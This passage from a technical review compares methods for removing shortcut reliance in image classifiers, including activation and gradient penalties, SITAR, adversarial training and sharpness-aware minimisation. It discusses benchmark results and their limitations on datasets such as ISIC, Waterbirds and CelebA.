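| Brightness (Bone Age) | 49.8 → 77.7 (78.8 → 78.8) | 46.3 → 74.2 (75.1 → 71.1) | 44.3 → 70.3 (78.2 → 77.6) |
| Hidden message (ISIC) | 34.9 → 57.0 (76.2 → 74.3) | 56.8 → 71.2 (81.8 → 78.5) | 62.9 → 75.6 (84.2 → 78.7) |
| Timestamp (ImageNet) | 43.5 → 62.6 (68.7 → 68.5) | 52.9 → 64.0 (66.7 → 66.5) | 53.2 → 70.8 (73.9 → 73.9) |
| Collar (CelebA) | 82.8 → 92.6 (93.7 → 93.6) | 58.3 → 75.3 (96.8 → 95.8) | 58.3 → 77.6 (96.6 → 92.0) |

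On average, the penalty raised accuracy on shortcut images by 18.7 points and lowered it on clean images by 1.8. An exactly flat boundary would give equal accuracy on both. VGG-16 came close to this on the X-rays, with a gap of about one point, but the gap was still 17 points on the skin photographs.

Accuracy also depended on how well the penalised direction matched the true one. When Dreyer and colleagues replaced the correlation-based vectors with regression-based ones in VGG-16, accuracy on shortcut images was lower for all three inserted shortcuts, as the tilted-direction calculation predicts.

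They also compared the penalty with P-ClArC, which deletes the direction and needs no training. At test time, it sets every image's activation along the concept vector to the average for images without the shortcut. On the X-rays with VGG-16, it did almost as well as the penalty (77.4% compared with 77.7%). But on the skin photographs with EfficientNet-B0, it reduced accuracy on clean images from 84.2% to 19.7%. One likely reason is that the later layers were not trained on such activations, whereas fine-tuning with a penalty lets them adapt.

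The older penalty on pixel gradients was less reliable than RR-ClArC's penalty inside the network. It raised accuracy on timestamped images by about 6 points in each network, compared with 11 to 19 points for RR-ClArC. It did not improve VGG-16's accuracy on the brightened X-rays, where the mask covers the whole image. For collars, however, its accuracy was within 2 points of RR-ClArC's in all three networks.

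### Penalties on marked pixels

Heo and colleagues tested pixel masks on four datasets in 2023. Ghitu and colleagues reran several of the same methods in 2025, using six datasets. The two papers share two authors, so the second isn't an independent replication, but comparing them is still useful for seeing how much a method's score changes when it is rerun.

Two real datasets appear in both, the ISIC skin lesions with their coloured patches and a set of plant images. The plant task is to tell healthy leaves from diseased ones, and the shortcut is the background. Heo and colleagues had no plant images from outside the laboratory, so they replaced the background of their test images with an average colour. The groups here are the two classes, so worst-group accuracy is the lower of the two class accuracies.

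The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over runs. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed alongside the Waterbirds dataset, uses group labels instead of masks and concentrates training on the group with the highest loss.

| Method | ISIC, 2023 | ISIC, 2025 | Plants, 2023 | Plants, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.9 ± 2.3 | 51.7 ± 3.1 | 54.8 ± 1.3 | 52.5 ± 10.0 |
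| Group DRO | 58.5 ± 10.7 | – | 58.0 ± 4.6 | – |
| Gradient penalty | 60.2 ± 7.4 | 63.0 ± 4.1 | 68.2 ± 1.4 | 64.8 ± 20.6 |
| Interval bounds | 64.2 ± 1.2 | 69.6 ± 11.7 | 73.8 ± 1.7 | 72.4 ± 21.2 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 65.2 ± 1.8 | 70.9 ± 2.1 | 80.1 ± 0.3 | 76.0 ± 5.1 |
| Worst-case search and gradient penalty | 67.5 ± 1.1 | – | 76.7 ± 2.8 | – |
| Rand-R4 (random samples) | – | 78.2 ± 4.5 | – | 66.5 ± 29.2 |
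| Adv-R4 (gradient search) | – | 66.7 ± 1.9 | – | 79.2 ± 5.7 |
| Cert-R4 (interval bounds on the gradient) | – | 71.5 ± 9.2 | – | 82.3 ± 1.1 |

In both papers, the gradient penalty beats ordinary training, interval bounds beat the gradient penalty, and the two together do best among the older methods. The R4 methods, which penalise the largest gradient in a region around each image, then beat the 2023 results, but no single version of R4 is best on every dataset. Rand-R4 has the highest score on ISIC but is unreliable on plants. Cert-R4 is best on plants, but on ISIC it is only 0.6 points ahead of the older combination, with a standard deviation of 9.2. Someone choosing a version before seeing the test results could therefore expect a smaller gain than the largest in each column. Ghitu and colleagues didn't test R4 against the 2023 combination that had done best on ISIC.

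Cert-R4's advantage is clearer on data with artificial shortcuts. On the version of Decoy-MNIST with grey squares in the corners, its worst-group accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 88.1% for interval bounds with a gradient penalty and 22.4% for ordinary training. On a set of small medical images with a similar added clue, the corresponding scores were 78.1%, 70.1% and 48.4%.

Heo and colleagues tested a gradient penalty and worst-case search on their own version of Decoy-MNIST, where a colour block fills half the image. Worst-group accuracy was 46.2% with the penalty alone, 51.4% with the search alone and 95.8% with both. This fits their gradient measurements, which showed that the penalty had weakened the network's response to the digit as well as to the block. Both parts have to be strong enough, since the combination's accuracy fell to 30.0% when the search covered only small changes (a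 radius of 0.1 instead of 3) and to 57.2% when the gradient penalty was negligible. The 46.2% figure is uncertain, because accuracy never exceeds 36.2% in an appendix that varies the penalty weight, and one row of that appendix repeats the group DRO figures exactly.

### What the skin-lesion gains consist of

The gains on ISIC look different when we separate the groups. None of the cancerous lesions has a patch, so the hard part of the task is distinguishing them from harmless lesions that also lack one. Heo and colleagues report these accuracies for each group, in percent, and we have added the average of the two unpatched groups.

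| Method | Harmless, no patch | Cancerous, no patch | Average of these two | Harmless, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.9 | 79.6 | 67.8 | 96.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1 | 63.2 | 65.2 | 99.0 |
| Interval bounds | 68.4 | 67.7 | 68.1 | 98.5 |
| Worst-case search and gradient penalty | 69.6 | 70.4 | 70.0 | 98.8 |

Compared with ordinary training, every method classifies more of the unpatched harmless lesions correctly but misses more cancers. The best combination gains 13.7 points on harmless lesions and loses 9.2 on cancers, so its average over the two groups is only 2.2 points higher. The gradient penalty's average is lower.

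A flatter boundary should produce this pattern. In the training data, a missing patch is evidence of cancer. An ordinary classifier that uses this evidence raises the cancer score of every unpatched image by roughly the same amount, which has the same effect on those images as lowering the threshold for calling a lesion cancerous. Ignoring the patch removes that shift, but so would raising the ordinary classifier's threshold. If raising it traded errors between the two groups one for one, worst-group accuracy would be about 67.8%, slightly above the best 2023 result. The ISIC scores therefore can't be used to distinguish a flat boundary from a moved threshold. That would require images from the missing group, cancerous lesions beside a patch, because a classifier that relies on the patch would miss them at any ordinary threshold.

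Heo and colleagues tested reliance on the patch more directly by painting over it with its average colour in the images of harmless lesions. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% after training with worst-case search, from 98.5% to 81.6% with interval bounds, and from 99.6% to 82.5% with interval bounds and a gradient penalty. A classifier with a flat boundary wouldn't have lost any accuracy. The painted area may confuse the networks, and the standard deviations after erasing are between 9.5 and 17 points, but falls of about 17 points or more suggest that all three still relied on the patch.

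### Larger changes and relative sensitivity

On the plant images, accuracy falls as the backgrounds become less like those in training. Heo and colleagues added random noise to the background at three strengths. As the noise grew stronger, worst-group accuracy fell from 67.2% to 60.6% to 50.8% with worst-case search and a gradient penalty, from 66.1% to 53.4% to 34.8% with the gradient penalty alone, and from 43.5% to 38.1% to 22.0% with ordinary training. Adding the search to the gradient penalty raised accuracy by about one point at the weakest noise and by 16 points at the strongest, as the theory predicts. Even with both methods, worst-group accuracy was close to chance at the strongest noise.

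Both papers also used Salient ImageNet, a set of photographs with masks marking the irrelevant regions. They report relative core sensitivity, which compares a network's accuracy when noise covers the irrelevant regions with its accuracy when noise covers the relevant ones (the maximum is 100). In Heo and colleagues' experiment, the gradient penalty raised this measure from 47.9 to 52.5. But accuracy fell from 87.5% to 82.2% with noise on the irrelevant regions, and from 96.4% to 88.3% on the original images. The measure rose even though the network became less accurate, because it depends on the difference between the two accuracies under noise and doesn't require either to be high.

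The combined method raised both the measure, to 65.0, and accuracy with noise, to 93.8%, while accuracy on the original images was 94.6%. In the 2025 experiments, Adv-R4 reached 68.5 on the measure and had the same accuracy on the original images as ordinary training, 99.1%.

Ghitu and colleagues also looked for the mechanism by calculating how much the gradient could vary around each image, separately for the marked and unmarked pixels. On Decoy-MNIST, the ratio of marked to unmarked variation was 1.5 with ordinary training and 0.024 with Cert-R4. On the plant images, the ratio was 0.91 with either method, although Cert-R4's worst-group accuracy was 30 points higher. The variation on the marked background fell from about 4,000 to 89, so the variation on the leaf must have fallen by about the same factor. By this measure, Cert-R4 smoothed the network's response to the whole image. The calculation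 uses loose interval bounds, so it may miss a real difference between leaf and background.

### Deeper networks and text

Heo and colleagues mostly used small networks. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023) argue in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals* that penalties on pixel gradients work less well in deeper networks. They added text to the corners of chest X-rays, "ABC" for healthy lungs and "XYZ" for pneumonia. In three example images, the deeper layers of a ResNet-18 trained with a gradient penalty still activated strongly where the text was.

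These images alone don't prove that the network used the labels, because a classifier can ignore a feature that is present in its representation. A better test, which Zhang and colleagues also used, is to swap the labels at test time and measure how much the performance changes. They report that their own method, which penalises activations at the marked positions in several layers, did better than the gradient penalty. Convolutional layers keep the layout of the image, so the same mask can be shrunk to fit each layer. But pushing these activations to zero suppresses everything at that location, so the method works better for a label in a corner than for a shortcut that overlaps the object.

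Dreyer and colleagues' results give this argument mixed support. In the same type of network, the pixel penalty worked well for collars but recovered only about 6 of the 14 points lost to the timestamp.

The extra time and memory needed for training are a clearer disadvantage. A gradient penalty requires second derivatives, and adding one slowed Zhang and colleagues' training of VGG-16 from 12.1 to 2.6 steps per second and raised memory use from 4.4 to 9.7 gigabytes. Their activation penalty ran at 11.8 steps per second with no extra memory. Heo and colleagues found that on ISIC, training with a gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training, interval bounds 2.2 times, and worst-case search with a gradient penalty 7 times.

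Ghitu and colleagues also tested text by adding a misleading clue to IMDB film reviews and training BERT, a language model from 2018, to classify them as positive or negative. With ordinary training, BERT scored 50.0% on average and 0.1% in the worst group. The gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy to 64.7% (standard deviation 19.7 points), and Adv-R4 raised it to 83.0% (standard deviation 12.3 points). The penalty can work on text when someone marks the misleading words. But BERT is tiny by current standards, and sorting reviews into two classes is much simpler than generating text, where a shortcut could affect the answer in many ways.

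### Guessing the shortcut on ColorMNIST

SITAR adds noise to the coordinates most correlated with the label, so nobody has to mark the shortcut. Pal and colleagues tested it on ColorMNIST with the same settings at four shortcut strengths, and compared it with two reweighting methods that also train without shortcut labels. JTT (Just Train Twice) trains a network, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first network got wrong. LfF (Learning from Failure) trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one, and gives more weight to the examples the biased model does poorly on.

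Each table entry gives percent accuracy under the training colouring rule, then accuracy when the link between colour and label is reversed.

| Colour matches label in training | Ordinary training | JTT | LfF | SITAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no shortcut) | 74.4 / 73.8 | 55.3 / 56.3 | 59.8 / 58.5 | 68.8 / 69.9 |
| 70% | 73.8 / 66.7 | 63.2 / 53.6 | 68.5 / 64.3 | 69.7 / 70.2 |
| 90% | 83.2 / 27.3 | 74.7 / 61.2 | 69.1 / 69.6 | 72.1 / 71.5 |
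| 100% | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 70.8 / 70.3 |

The strongest evidence that SITAR flattens the boundary is that its two scores never differ by more than 1.1 points. Both are also close to 75%, the highest accuracy possible from shape alone. When colour predicts the label perfectly, the other three methods score 0% on reversed colours. JTT and LfF fail there because they depend on training examples where colour predicts the wrong label, and this training set has none.

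At a 90% match, SITAR stands out less, as LfF comes within 2 points of it on reversed colours. Ordinary training scores 27.3% in this comparison but only about 10% in Pal and colleagues' ablations at the same match, so the baseline depends on the set-up.

The 70% row tests the assumption behind the method. Colour's correlation with the label is then 0.4, while shape's is up to 0.5, so the shortcut is no longer the better predictor. SITAR still reaches 70.2% on reversed colours, probably because the autoencoder spreads shape over several low-scoring coordinates, so a weaker shortcut can still have the highest score if it occupies a single coordinate. There is also less to gain at this strength, because the most accurate rule already follows shape when shape and colour disagree. Ordinary training is only 3.5 points behind.

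When there is no shortcut, SITAR lowers accuracy by 5.6 points, from 74.4% with ordinary training to 68.8%. Colour does not help predict the label in this case, so the noise mostly affects shape. Someone who applies SITAR as a precaution, without knowing whether there is a shortcut to correct, risks this loss.

### Training without minority groups

Pal and colleagues then trained networks without pretraining on 64×64-pixel images from Waterbirds and CelebA, leaving out the minority groups. For CelebA, they used the usual hair-colour task and a second task, predicting whether annotators had called the person attractive, with smiling as the shortcut.

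The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets. Chroma-VAE also uses an autoencoder, but it is designed to confine the shortcut to one part of the representation, and it classifies from the rest.

| Method | CelebA, hair colour | CelebA, attractiveness | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.5 ± 4.3 (64.2) | 15.3 ± 1.3 (54.4) | 23.9 ± 2.1 (56.8) |
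| Chroma-VAE | 54.4 (82.0) | 53.1 (66.9) | 11.2 ± 2.7 (70.5) |
| SITAR | 58.9 ± 2.5 (81.1) | 61.0 ± 1.7 (63.6) | 31.0 ± 1.8 (57.1) |

On CelebA, the gains over ordinary training are far larger than the variation between runs. The attractiveness result looks most like what a flat boundary would produce, because worst-group accuracy is less than 3 points below the average. For hair colour, the 4.5-point lead over Chroma-VAE is less certain. The test set has only 180 blond men, and if they are the worst group, the standard error of their accuracy due to sample size is about 3.7 points.

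With SITAR, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is still only 31%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Even if the worst group was waterbirds on land, which make up 11% of the test set, the 7-point improvement there should have raised average accuracy by 0.8 points. The average rose by only 0.3 points, so accuracy across the other groups combined must have fallen slightly.

Pal and colleagues attribute the weak result to the background, which they consider too complex for the autoencoder to separate cleanly. But the consistency loss also penalised the squared slope 10,000 times less than on ColorMNIST. The experiment doesn't show whether the autoencoder failed to isolate the background or the noise was too small to make the classifier ignore the background.

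Using image pairs, Surner and colleagues reached 86.3% accuracy on a similar version of Waterbirds, but those pairs provide direct evidence that the background doesn't matter, whereas SITAR infers this from correlations.

### Comparison with reweighting and retraining

Pal and colleagues also ran SITAR on features from pretrained networks, this time with the minority groups in the training data. SITAR and JTT have similar supervision here, because both train with class labels alone but need group labels in the validation data to choose the final model by its worst-group accuracy. Pal and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets.

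| Method | CelebA, hair colour | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.2 (95.6) | 72.6 (97.3) |
| LfF | 77.2 (85.1) | 78.0 (91.2) |
| JTT | 81.1 (88.0) | 86.7 (93.3) |
| SITAR | 81.1 (92.9) | 87.3 (93.1) |

SITAR and JTT have similar worst-group accuracy. SITAR leads by 0.6 points on Waterbirds, but this is less than the standard error, which is about 1.3 points at this accuracy because the smallest test groups have only 642 images each. Its main advantage is on CelebA, where its average accuracy is 4.9 points higher at the same worst-group accuracy. If that holds across repeated runs, SITAR gives up less accuracy on common cases than JTT does to improve accuracy on rare ones. Pal and colleagues also report an average accuracy of 71.7% on BAR, a dataset of people performing six actions against typical backgrounds, compared with 68.5% for JTT and 60.5% for ordinary training.

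Between two experiments on Waterbirds, accuracy rose from 31.0% to 87.3% with SITAR and from 23.9% to 72.6% with ordinary training. Pal and colleagues take SITAR's improvement as confirmation that the earlier problem was in the autoencoder and not in SITAR's objective. However, the second experiment also had pretrained features, larger images and training examples from every group, all of which help without SITAR. Its noise was also ten times larger.

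It is not entirely clear what SITAR changed in these experiments. The main text first describes the pretrained encoder as frozen but later as fine-tuned, and the appendix also describes fine-tuning. If the encoder was frozen, the result would come from using existing features differently, but fine-tuning could also have let SITAR change the features themselves.

Anyone with a group-labelled validation set can use it to select a model, or can use the labels more directly by retraining the network's last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. Izmailov and colleagues' findings on ordinarily trained representations suggest that retraining would be a strong alternative. Pal and colleagues don't compare SITAR with it, so their results show that SITAR can match one reweighting method, but not that flattening is the best use of a group-labelled validation set.

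Heo and colleagues compare their methods with group DRO, and both their combinations have higher worst-group accuracy on all three datasets where they report it. As they acknowledge, the supervision isn't equal, because a mask shows which pixels to ignore in each image and a group label doesn't. Group DRO is also at a disadvantage on the plant and digit data, where the groups are simply the classes, so balancing them doesn't separate images where the shortcut helps from those where it misleads. On ISIC, the groups do record the patch, but group DRO's standard deviation of 10.7 points is too large to rank it against the gradient penalty.

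### A new hospital

Camelyon17 is the only one of these tests where the whole setting changes at once. On slides from the new hospitals, SITAR scored 83.3 ± 2.1% (mean ± standard deviation), compared with 81.6 ± 0.6% for ordinary training and 81.8 ± 2.5% for JTT. SITAR's lead over ordinary training is 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 if each method had five runs, which is weak evidence of an improvement.

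Pal and colleagues conclude that SITAR found and suppressed the staining differences between hospitals in Camelyon17, but accuracy alone can't establish this. On ColorMNIST with a 90% match, SITAR lost 11 points of accuracy under the training rule because it stopped using a colour that did predict the label there. On Camelyon17, accuracy on the training hospitals fell by only 0.2 points, from 95.6% to 95.4%. Either the hospital contributed little to the ordinary classifier's accuracy, or SITAR still relied on it almost as much. Digitally restaining the same slides and checking whether the predictions change would test the conclusion directly.

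## Smoothing that is not aimed at the shortcut

The methods in the previous sections all need information about the shortcut, such as a mask, a concept vector, a set of image pairs or a correlation with the label. Smoothing the whole model would need none of this. Some smoothing methods make the output less sensitive to every change in the input. Others look for weights that can change slightly without raising the training loss.

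### Equal penalties in every direction

A uniform Jacobian penalty, $\lambda\sum_i\|J_i\|^2$, sums the squared sensitivities along all coordinates with equal weight. In a linear model, this is the ridge penalty on the weights.

Suppose a classifier's score changes by at most $L$ per unit of movement in any direction. If two classes lie a distance $D$ apart along some feature, that feature can separate their scores by at most $LD$. For the same sensitivity, the feature along which the classes lie furthest apart gives the largest separation, whether or not it is a shortcut.

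The linear example shows how much this matters. Multiply the shortcut and its noise by $k$, so that it carries the same information but covers $k$ times the distance. If $w_2$ is the shortcut's weight in the original units, the penalty becomes $\lambda(w_1^2+w_2^2/k^2)$, and the solution is

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=\frac{1+\lambda}{0.25+\lambda/k^2}.$$

The ratio is 4 without a penalty and approaches $k^2$ as the penalty grows.

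| Scale of the shortcut, $k$ | Shortcut weight under a very heavy penalty, when core weight is 1 | Accuracy, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 77.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 9.0% |
| 3 | 9 | 4.1% |

Without a penalty, accuracy on reversed examples is 9.0% at every scale. A uniform penalty therefore raises accuracy when the shortcut is small, leaves it unchanged at $k=2$ and lowers it at larger $k$. Image backgrounds may often be in the range where the penalty lowers accuracy. At equal contrast per pixel, distance grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so a background with four times as many pixels as the bird spans twice the distance.

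Pal and colleagues tested uniform noise on ColorMNIST by setting every shortcut score $v_i$ to 1. Accuracy on reversed colours did not improve, whereas SITAR, which adds noise in proportion to the scores, brought it close to the best that shape allows. At the same overall noise level $\alpha$, the uniform control adds more noise to the colour coordinate than SITAR does, because colour's score in SITAR is only about 0.72. SITAR's advantage must therefore come from adding less noise to shape.

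A rough linear calculation gives the same result. Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1, as the autoencoder encourages. A heavy uniform penalty then makes each weight proportional to that coordinate's correlation with the label. If the weights equal the correlations, colour contributes about 0.65 to the score on average and shape contributes at most 0.5, however many coordinates encode shape. The classifier therefore usually predicts the label that colour indicates when the two disagree.

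### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is another way to smooth a whole network. At each step, it changes every input to raise the loss as much as possible within a limit $\epsilon$, then trains the network on the changed inputs. The worst-case search of Heo and colleagues changes only marked pixels.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, showed that changing all the features can increase reliance on shortcuts. They analysed a linear model that predicts a number $Y$ from Gaussian features $X$, where $Y$ depends only on the core features. With enough data, ordinary training gives the shortcuts no weight. For weights $\theta$, the worst allowed change raises the absolute error from $|Y-\theta\cdot X|$ to $|Y-\theta\cdot X|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$. If $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error without an attack,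 the average squared error under attack is

$$\Big(1-\frac2\pi\Big)\sigma^2+\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\sigma+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2 .$$

The attack therefore acts as a penalty on the size of the weights, and $\|\theta\|_q$ measures that size differently depending on what $\epsilon$ limits.

To see why this can favour shortcuts, suppose the shortcut is an exact copy of the core feature in training. Giving the core feature a weight of 1 produces the same predictions as giving each feature a weight of one half, but the penalties can differ.

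| What $\epsilon$ limits | Size penalised | Core feature only | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes ($\ell_1$) | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| Length of the change ($\ell_2$) | Length of the weight vector | 1 | 0.71 |
| Largest single change ($\ell_\infty$) | Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1 |

Using both features forces an attacker with an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ limit to divide a fixed budget between them, but an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ limit can change both by the full amount, so using both gives no advantage. If the shortcut has a larger scale, $\ell_\infty$ training favours it. For example, if the shortcut is three times as large as the core feature, a weight of 1/3 on the shortcut alone gives the same predictions with a penalty of 1/3, so $\ell_\infty$ training drops the core feature.

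Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with inexact copies. The share of squared weight on the shortcuts grew with $\epsilon$ under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ limits, but under $\ell_\infty$ it grew only when they scaled up the shortcuts.

They then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten with an $\ell_2$ limit and ten with an $\ell_\infty$ limit. They froze each network and trained a new last layer on Waterbirds. All of the $\ell_2$ networks and six of the $\ell_\infty$ networks had a larger accuracy gap between birds on typical and untypical backgrounds than an ordinary network did.

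Results on ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes, were similar. Moayeri and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell when objects were pasted onto random backgrounds instead of backgrounds from their own class. It fell more than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks. An $\ell_2$-trained ResNet-50 with $\epsilon=5$ lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

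This is good evidence for $\ell_2$ training, but five or six networks out of ten provide little evidence about $\ell_\infty$ training. The theory predicts that the effect of $\ell_\infty$ training depends on the shortcut's scale, which these experiments did not measure.

Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy, so Moayeri and colleagues checked whether the harm was specific to images where shortcuts fail. Accuracy on blurred and noisy ImageNet images fell in proportion to ordinary accuracy, but it fell further on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects in people's homes. They attribute the extra loss to shortcuts, but ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects, which alters how the objects themselves look.

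Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, identified cases where $\ell_\infty$ perturbations reduce reliance on a shortcut. They trained a linear classifier on Gaussian data, perturbed the data against it and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. The perturbation helped on balanced test data when the shortcut's correlation with the label was moderate. When the correlation was very strong, it helped only if the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the shortcut did.

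We can see why from the average signal in each feature. Suppose the core feature is centred at the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and the shortcut is centred at the label in a fraction $\zeta$ of examples and at the opposite value in the rest. The attack moves both features by $\epsilon$ against the label, so the core feature's average signal falls from 1 to $1-\epsilon$ and the shortcut's falls from $2\zeta-1$ to $2\zeta-1-\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the core feature loses 20% of its signal. The shortcut loses 50% if it matches the label 70% of the time, but only 22% if it matches 95% of the time. In the 95% case, the attack weakens the two features almost equally unless the core feature has a larger signal to begin with.

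Wang and colleagues found similar results with standard adversarial training, which recomputes the perturbations at every step. But all their data were artificial, so the results don't show how often photographs meet these conditions.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Smoothing can also target the training loss as a function of the network's weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for a flat minimum of this loss by updating the weights $w$ in two steps.

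1. It moves a fixed distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss $L$ fastest, to $\tilde w=w+\rho\,\nabla L(w)/\|\nabla L(w)\|$.
2. It computes the gradient at $\tilde w$, returns to $w$ and takes an ordinary training step with that gradient.

The loss at $\tilde w$ is approximately $L(w)+\rho\|\nabla L(w)\|$, so SAM favours weights surrounded by low loss over weights in a narrow valley.

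Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, studied how SAM affects the features a network learns. After training the network, they used balanced data to fit a linear classifier that predicts either the core feature or the shortcut from the network's representation. The table gives the classifier's error in percent, with the standard deviation over four runs.

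| Feature | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, hair colour (core) | 10.9 ± 1.2 | 8.7 ± 0.5 |
| CelebA, gender (shortcut) | 20.9 ± 0.9 | 15.1 ± 1.1 |
| Waterbirds, bird type (core) | 11.7 ± 2.3 | 7.8 ± 0.5 |
| Waterbirds, background (shortcut) | 21.8 ± 1.0 | 19.7 ± 2.0 |

SAM lowered the error for all four features, including both shortcuts, and on CelebA it lowered the error for the shortcut most. The network's representation improved, but these measurements don't show that its own predictions relied less on the shortcut. Benefiting from the better core features may still require retraining the last layer on balanced data.

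Springer and colleagues explain the improvement without referring to flatness. They used toy data with an easy feature and a hard one, each of which predicts the label perfectly, and a version of SAM whose first step changes only the last layer. Suppose the score is $v_e\Phi_e+v_h\Phi_h$ and both weights equal 1. A positive example has $\Phi_e=4$ for the easy feature and $\Phi_h=1$ for the hard one. The first step, which raises the loss, lowers each weight by an amount proportional to the value of its feature. With $\rho=0.5$, $v_e$ becomes 0.51 and $v_h$ becomes 0.88.

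This changes the training step in two ways. The example's score falls from 5 to 2.9, which increases its influence on the gradient about 7.5 times, so the example can still help train the hard feature even though the easy feature already classifies it well. The hard feature's learning rate also rises by a factor of 1.7 relative to the easy feature's. In the toy experiments, each effect alone improved the hard feature, and the two together matched the simplified SAM. On CelebA and Waterbirds, Springer and colleagues confirmed the change in the examples' influence but could not check the learning rates directly.

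### Adding group labels

Better features don't always improve worst-group accuracy. In *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (CVPR 2025), Kim, Park and colleagues tested ASAM, a variant of SAM that adjusts the first step to the size of each weight. They also proposed ASGDRO (Adaptive Sharpness-aware Group Distributionally Robust Optimization), which combines ASAM with group DRO by measuring each group's loss after the first step.

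The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. CivilComments is a collection of online comments.

| Method | ColorMNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0 | 63.7 | 47.8 | 56.0 |
| ASAM, no group labels | 34.1 | 72.4 | 46.5 | 58.9 |
| Group DRO | 68.6 | 90.6 | 87.2 | 70.0 |
| ASGDRO | 74.2 | 91.4 | 91.0 | 71.8 |

On CelebA, ASAM did no better than ordinary training. On Waterbirds, it gained 8.7 points over ordinary training, compared with 26.9 for group DRO, and adding ASAM to group DRO gained only another 0.8. Most of the improvement comes from the group labels that group DRO uses. Kim and colleagues took the figures for ordinary training and group DRO from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may explain some of the smaller gaps.

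ASGDRO's main purpose is to make a model use several core features, so that it can still recognise a bird whose feet are under water. Kim and colleagues tested this on digits with two core features, colour and shape, and the position of a box as the shortcut. When the test images had neither colour nor a box, accuracy was 69.2% (standard deviation 6.2 points) with ASGDRO and 61.4% with group DRO.

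Their theorem about this covers a linear model with $p$ core features that all equal 1. The flattest solution gives each feature a weight of $1/p$, but this result does not require the features to be core. If one of two features were a shortcut that matched perfectly in training, it would also get half the weight, and reversing it would reduce the score to zero. Weight flatness alone therefore spreads reliance across features, as $\ell_2$ adversarial training does. ASGDRO can remove a shortcut because it also upweights groups where the shortcut misleads, so the training data must contain such groups.

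ASGDRO also did well on new domains, where the role of shortcuts is less clear. Its accuracy on the new hospital in Camelyon17 was 81.0%, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training. But Pal and colleagues report 81.6% for ordinary training on the same benchmark, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. ASGDRO averaged 65.9% on DomainBed, a benchmark whose test images come from unseen domains, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training and 65.1% for GSAM, a sharpness-based method that doesn't use group labels.

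### A bound based on sharpness

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, offer a theoretical reason to expect flat minima to help on shifted data. They divide the space of labelled examples into $K$ cells. Let $M$ be the largest possible loss, $n$ the number of examples and $\tau$ the largest difference in loss between a training example and any other point in its cell. Let $d$ be the sum, over all cells, of the difference between the cell's share of the training data and its share of the test data. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

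$$L_{\text{test}}\le L_{\text{train}}+M d+2\tau+3M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} .$$

Another theorem bounds $\tau$ using sharpness, which Zou and colleagues define as the squared length of the weight vector times the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. The theorem applies to a network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights are random and fixed. It also assumes that the loss varies smoothly within each cell and that the training example with the highest loss in each cell lies near a point where the loss is at its minimum.

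The bound guarantees little when a shortcut reverses. In ColorMNIST, the match between colour and label falls from 90% to 10% at test time. If the cells separate the two colours, $d$ is at least $0.8+0.8=1.6$, so the bound exceeds $M$ and is uninformative. If each cell contains both colours, $d$ can be small, but $\tau$ then includes the change in loss when the colour changes, which is large for any classifier that relies on colour. The bound can therefore be useful only if the classifier already has low sensitivity to colour.

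The experiments have a similar limitation. On rotated digits, networks at flatter minima were more accurate at rotation angles missing from training, but the angle does not predict the digit, so it is not a shortcut. Zou and colleagues also trained ridge regression and then gradually turned the true weight vector until it pointed the opposite way. Stronger penalties gave flatter solutions and smaller errors. But after the full reversal, a model that had learned the original rule perfectly would have an average squared error of 4, while one that always predicts zero would have an error of 1. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore come from shrinking the predictions.

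### Objections to sharpness

A network's sharpness can change without any change in its predictions. For example, if the score is $b\,\text{ReLU}(ax)$, multiplying $a$ by 10 and dividing $b$ by 10 leaves every prediction the same but makes the curvature of the loss with respect to $b$ 100 times larger. Dinh and colleagues (2017) raised this objection to explaining accuracy by flatness. Kim, Lim and Song (2022) acknowledge in an earlier preprint on ASGDRO, *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, that such symmetries weaken the link between flatness and accuracy.

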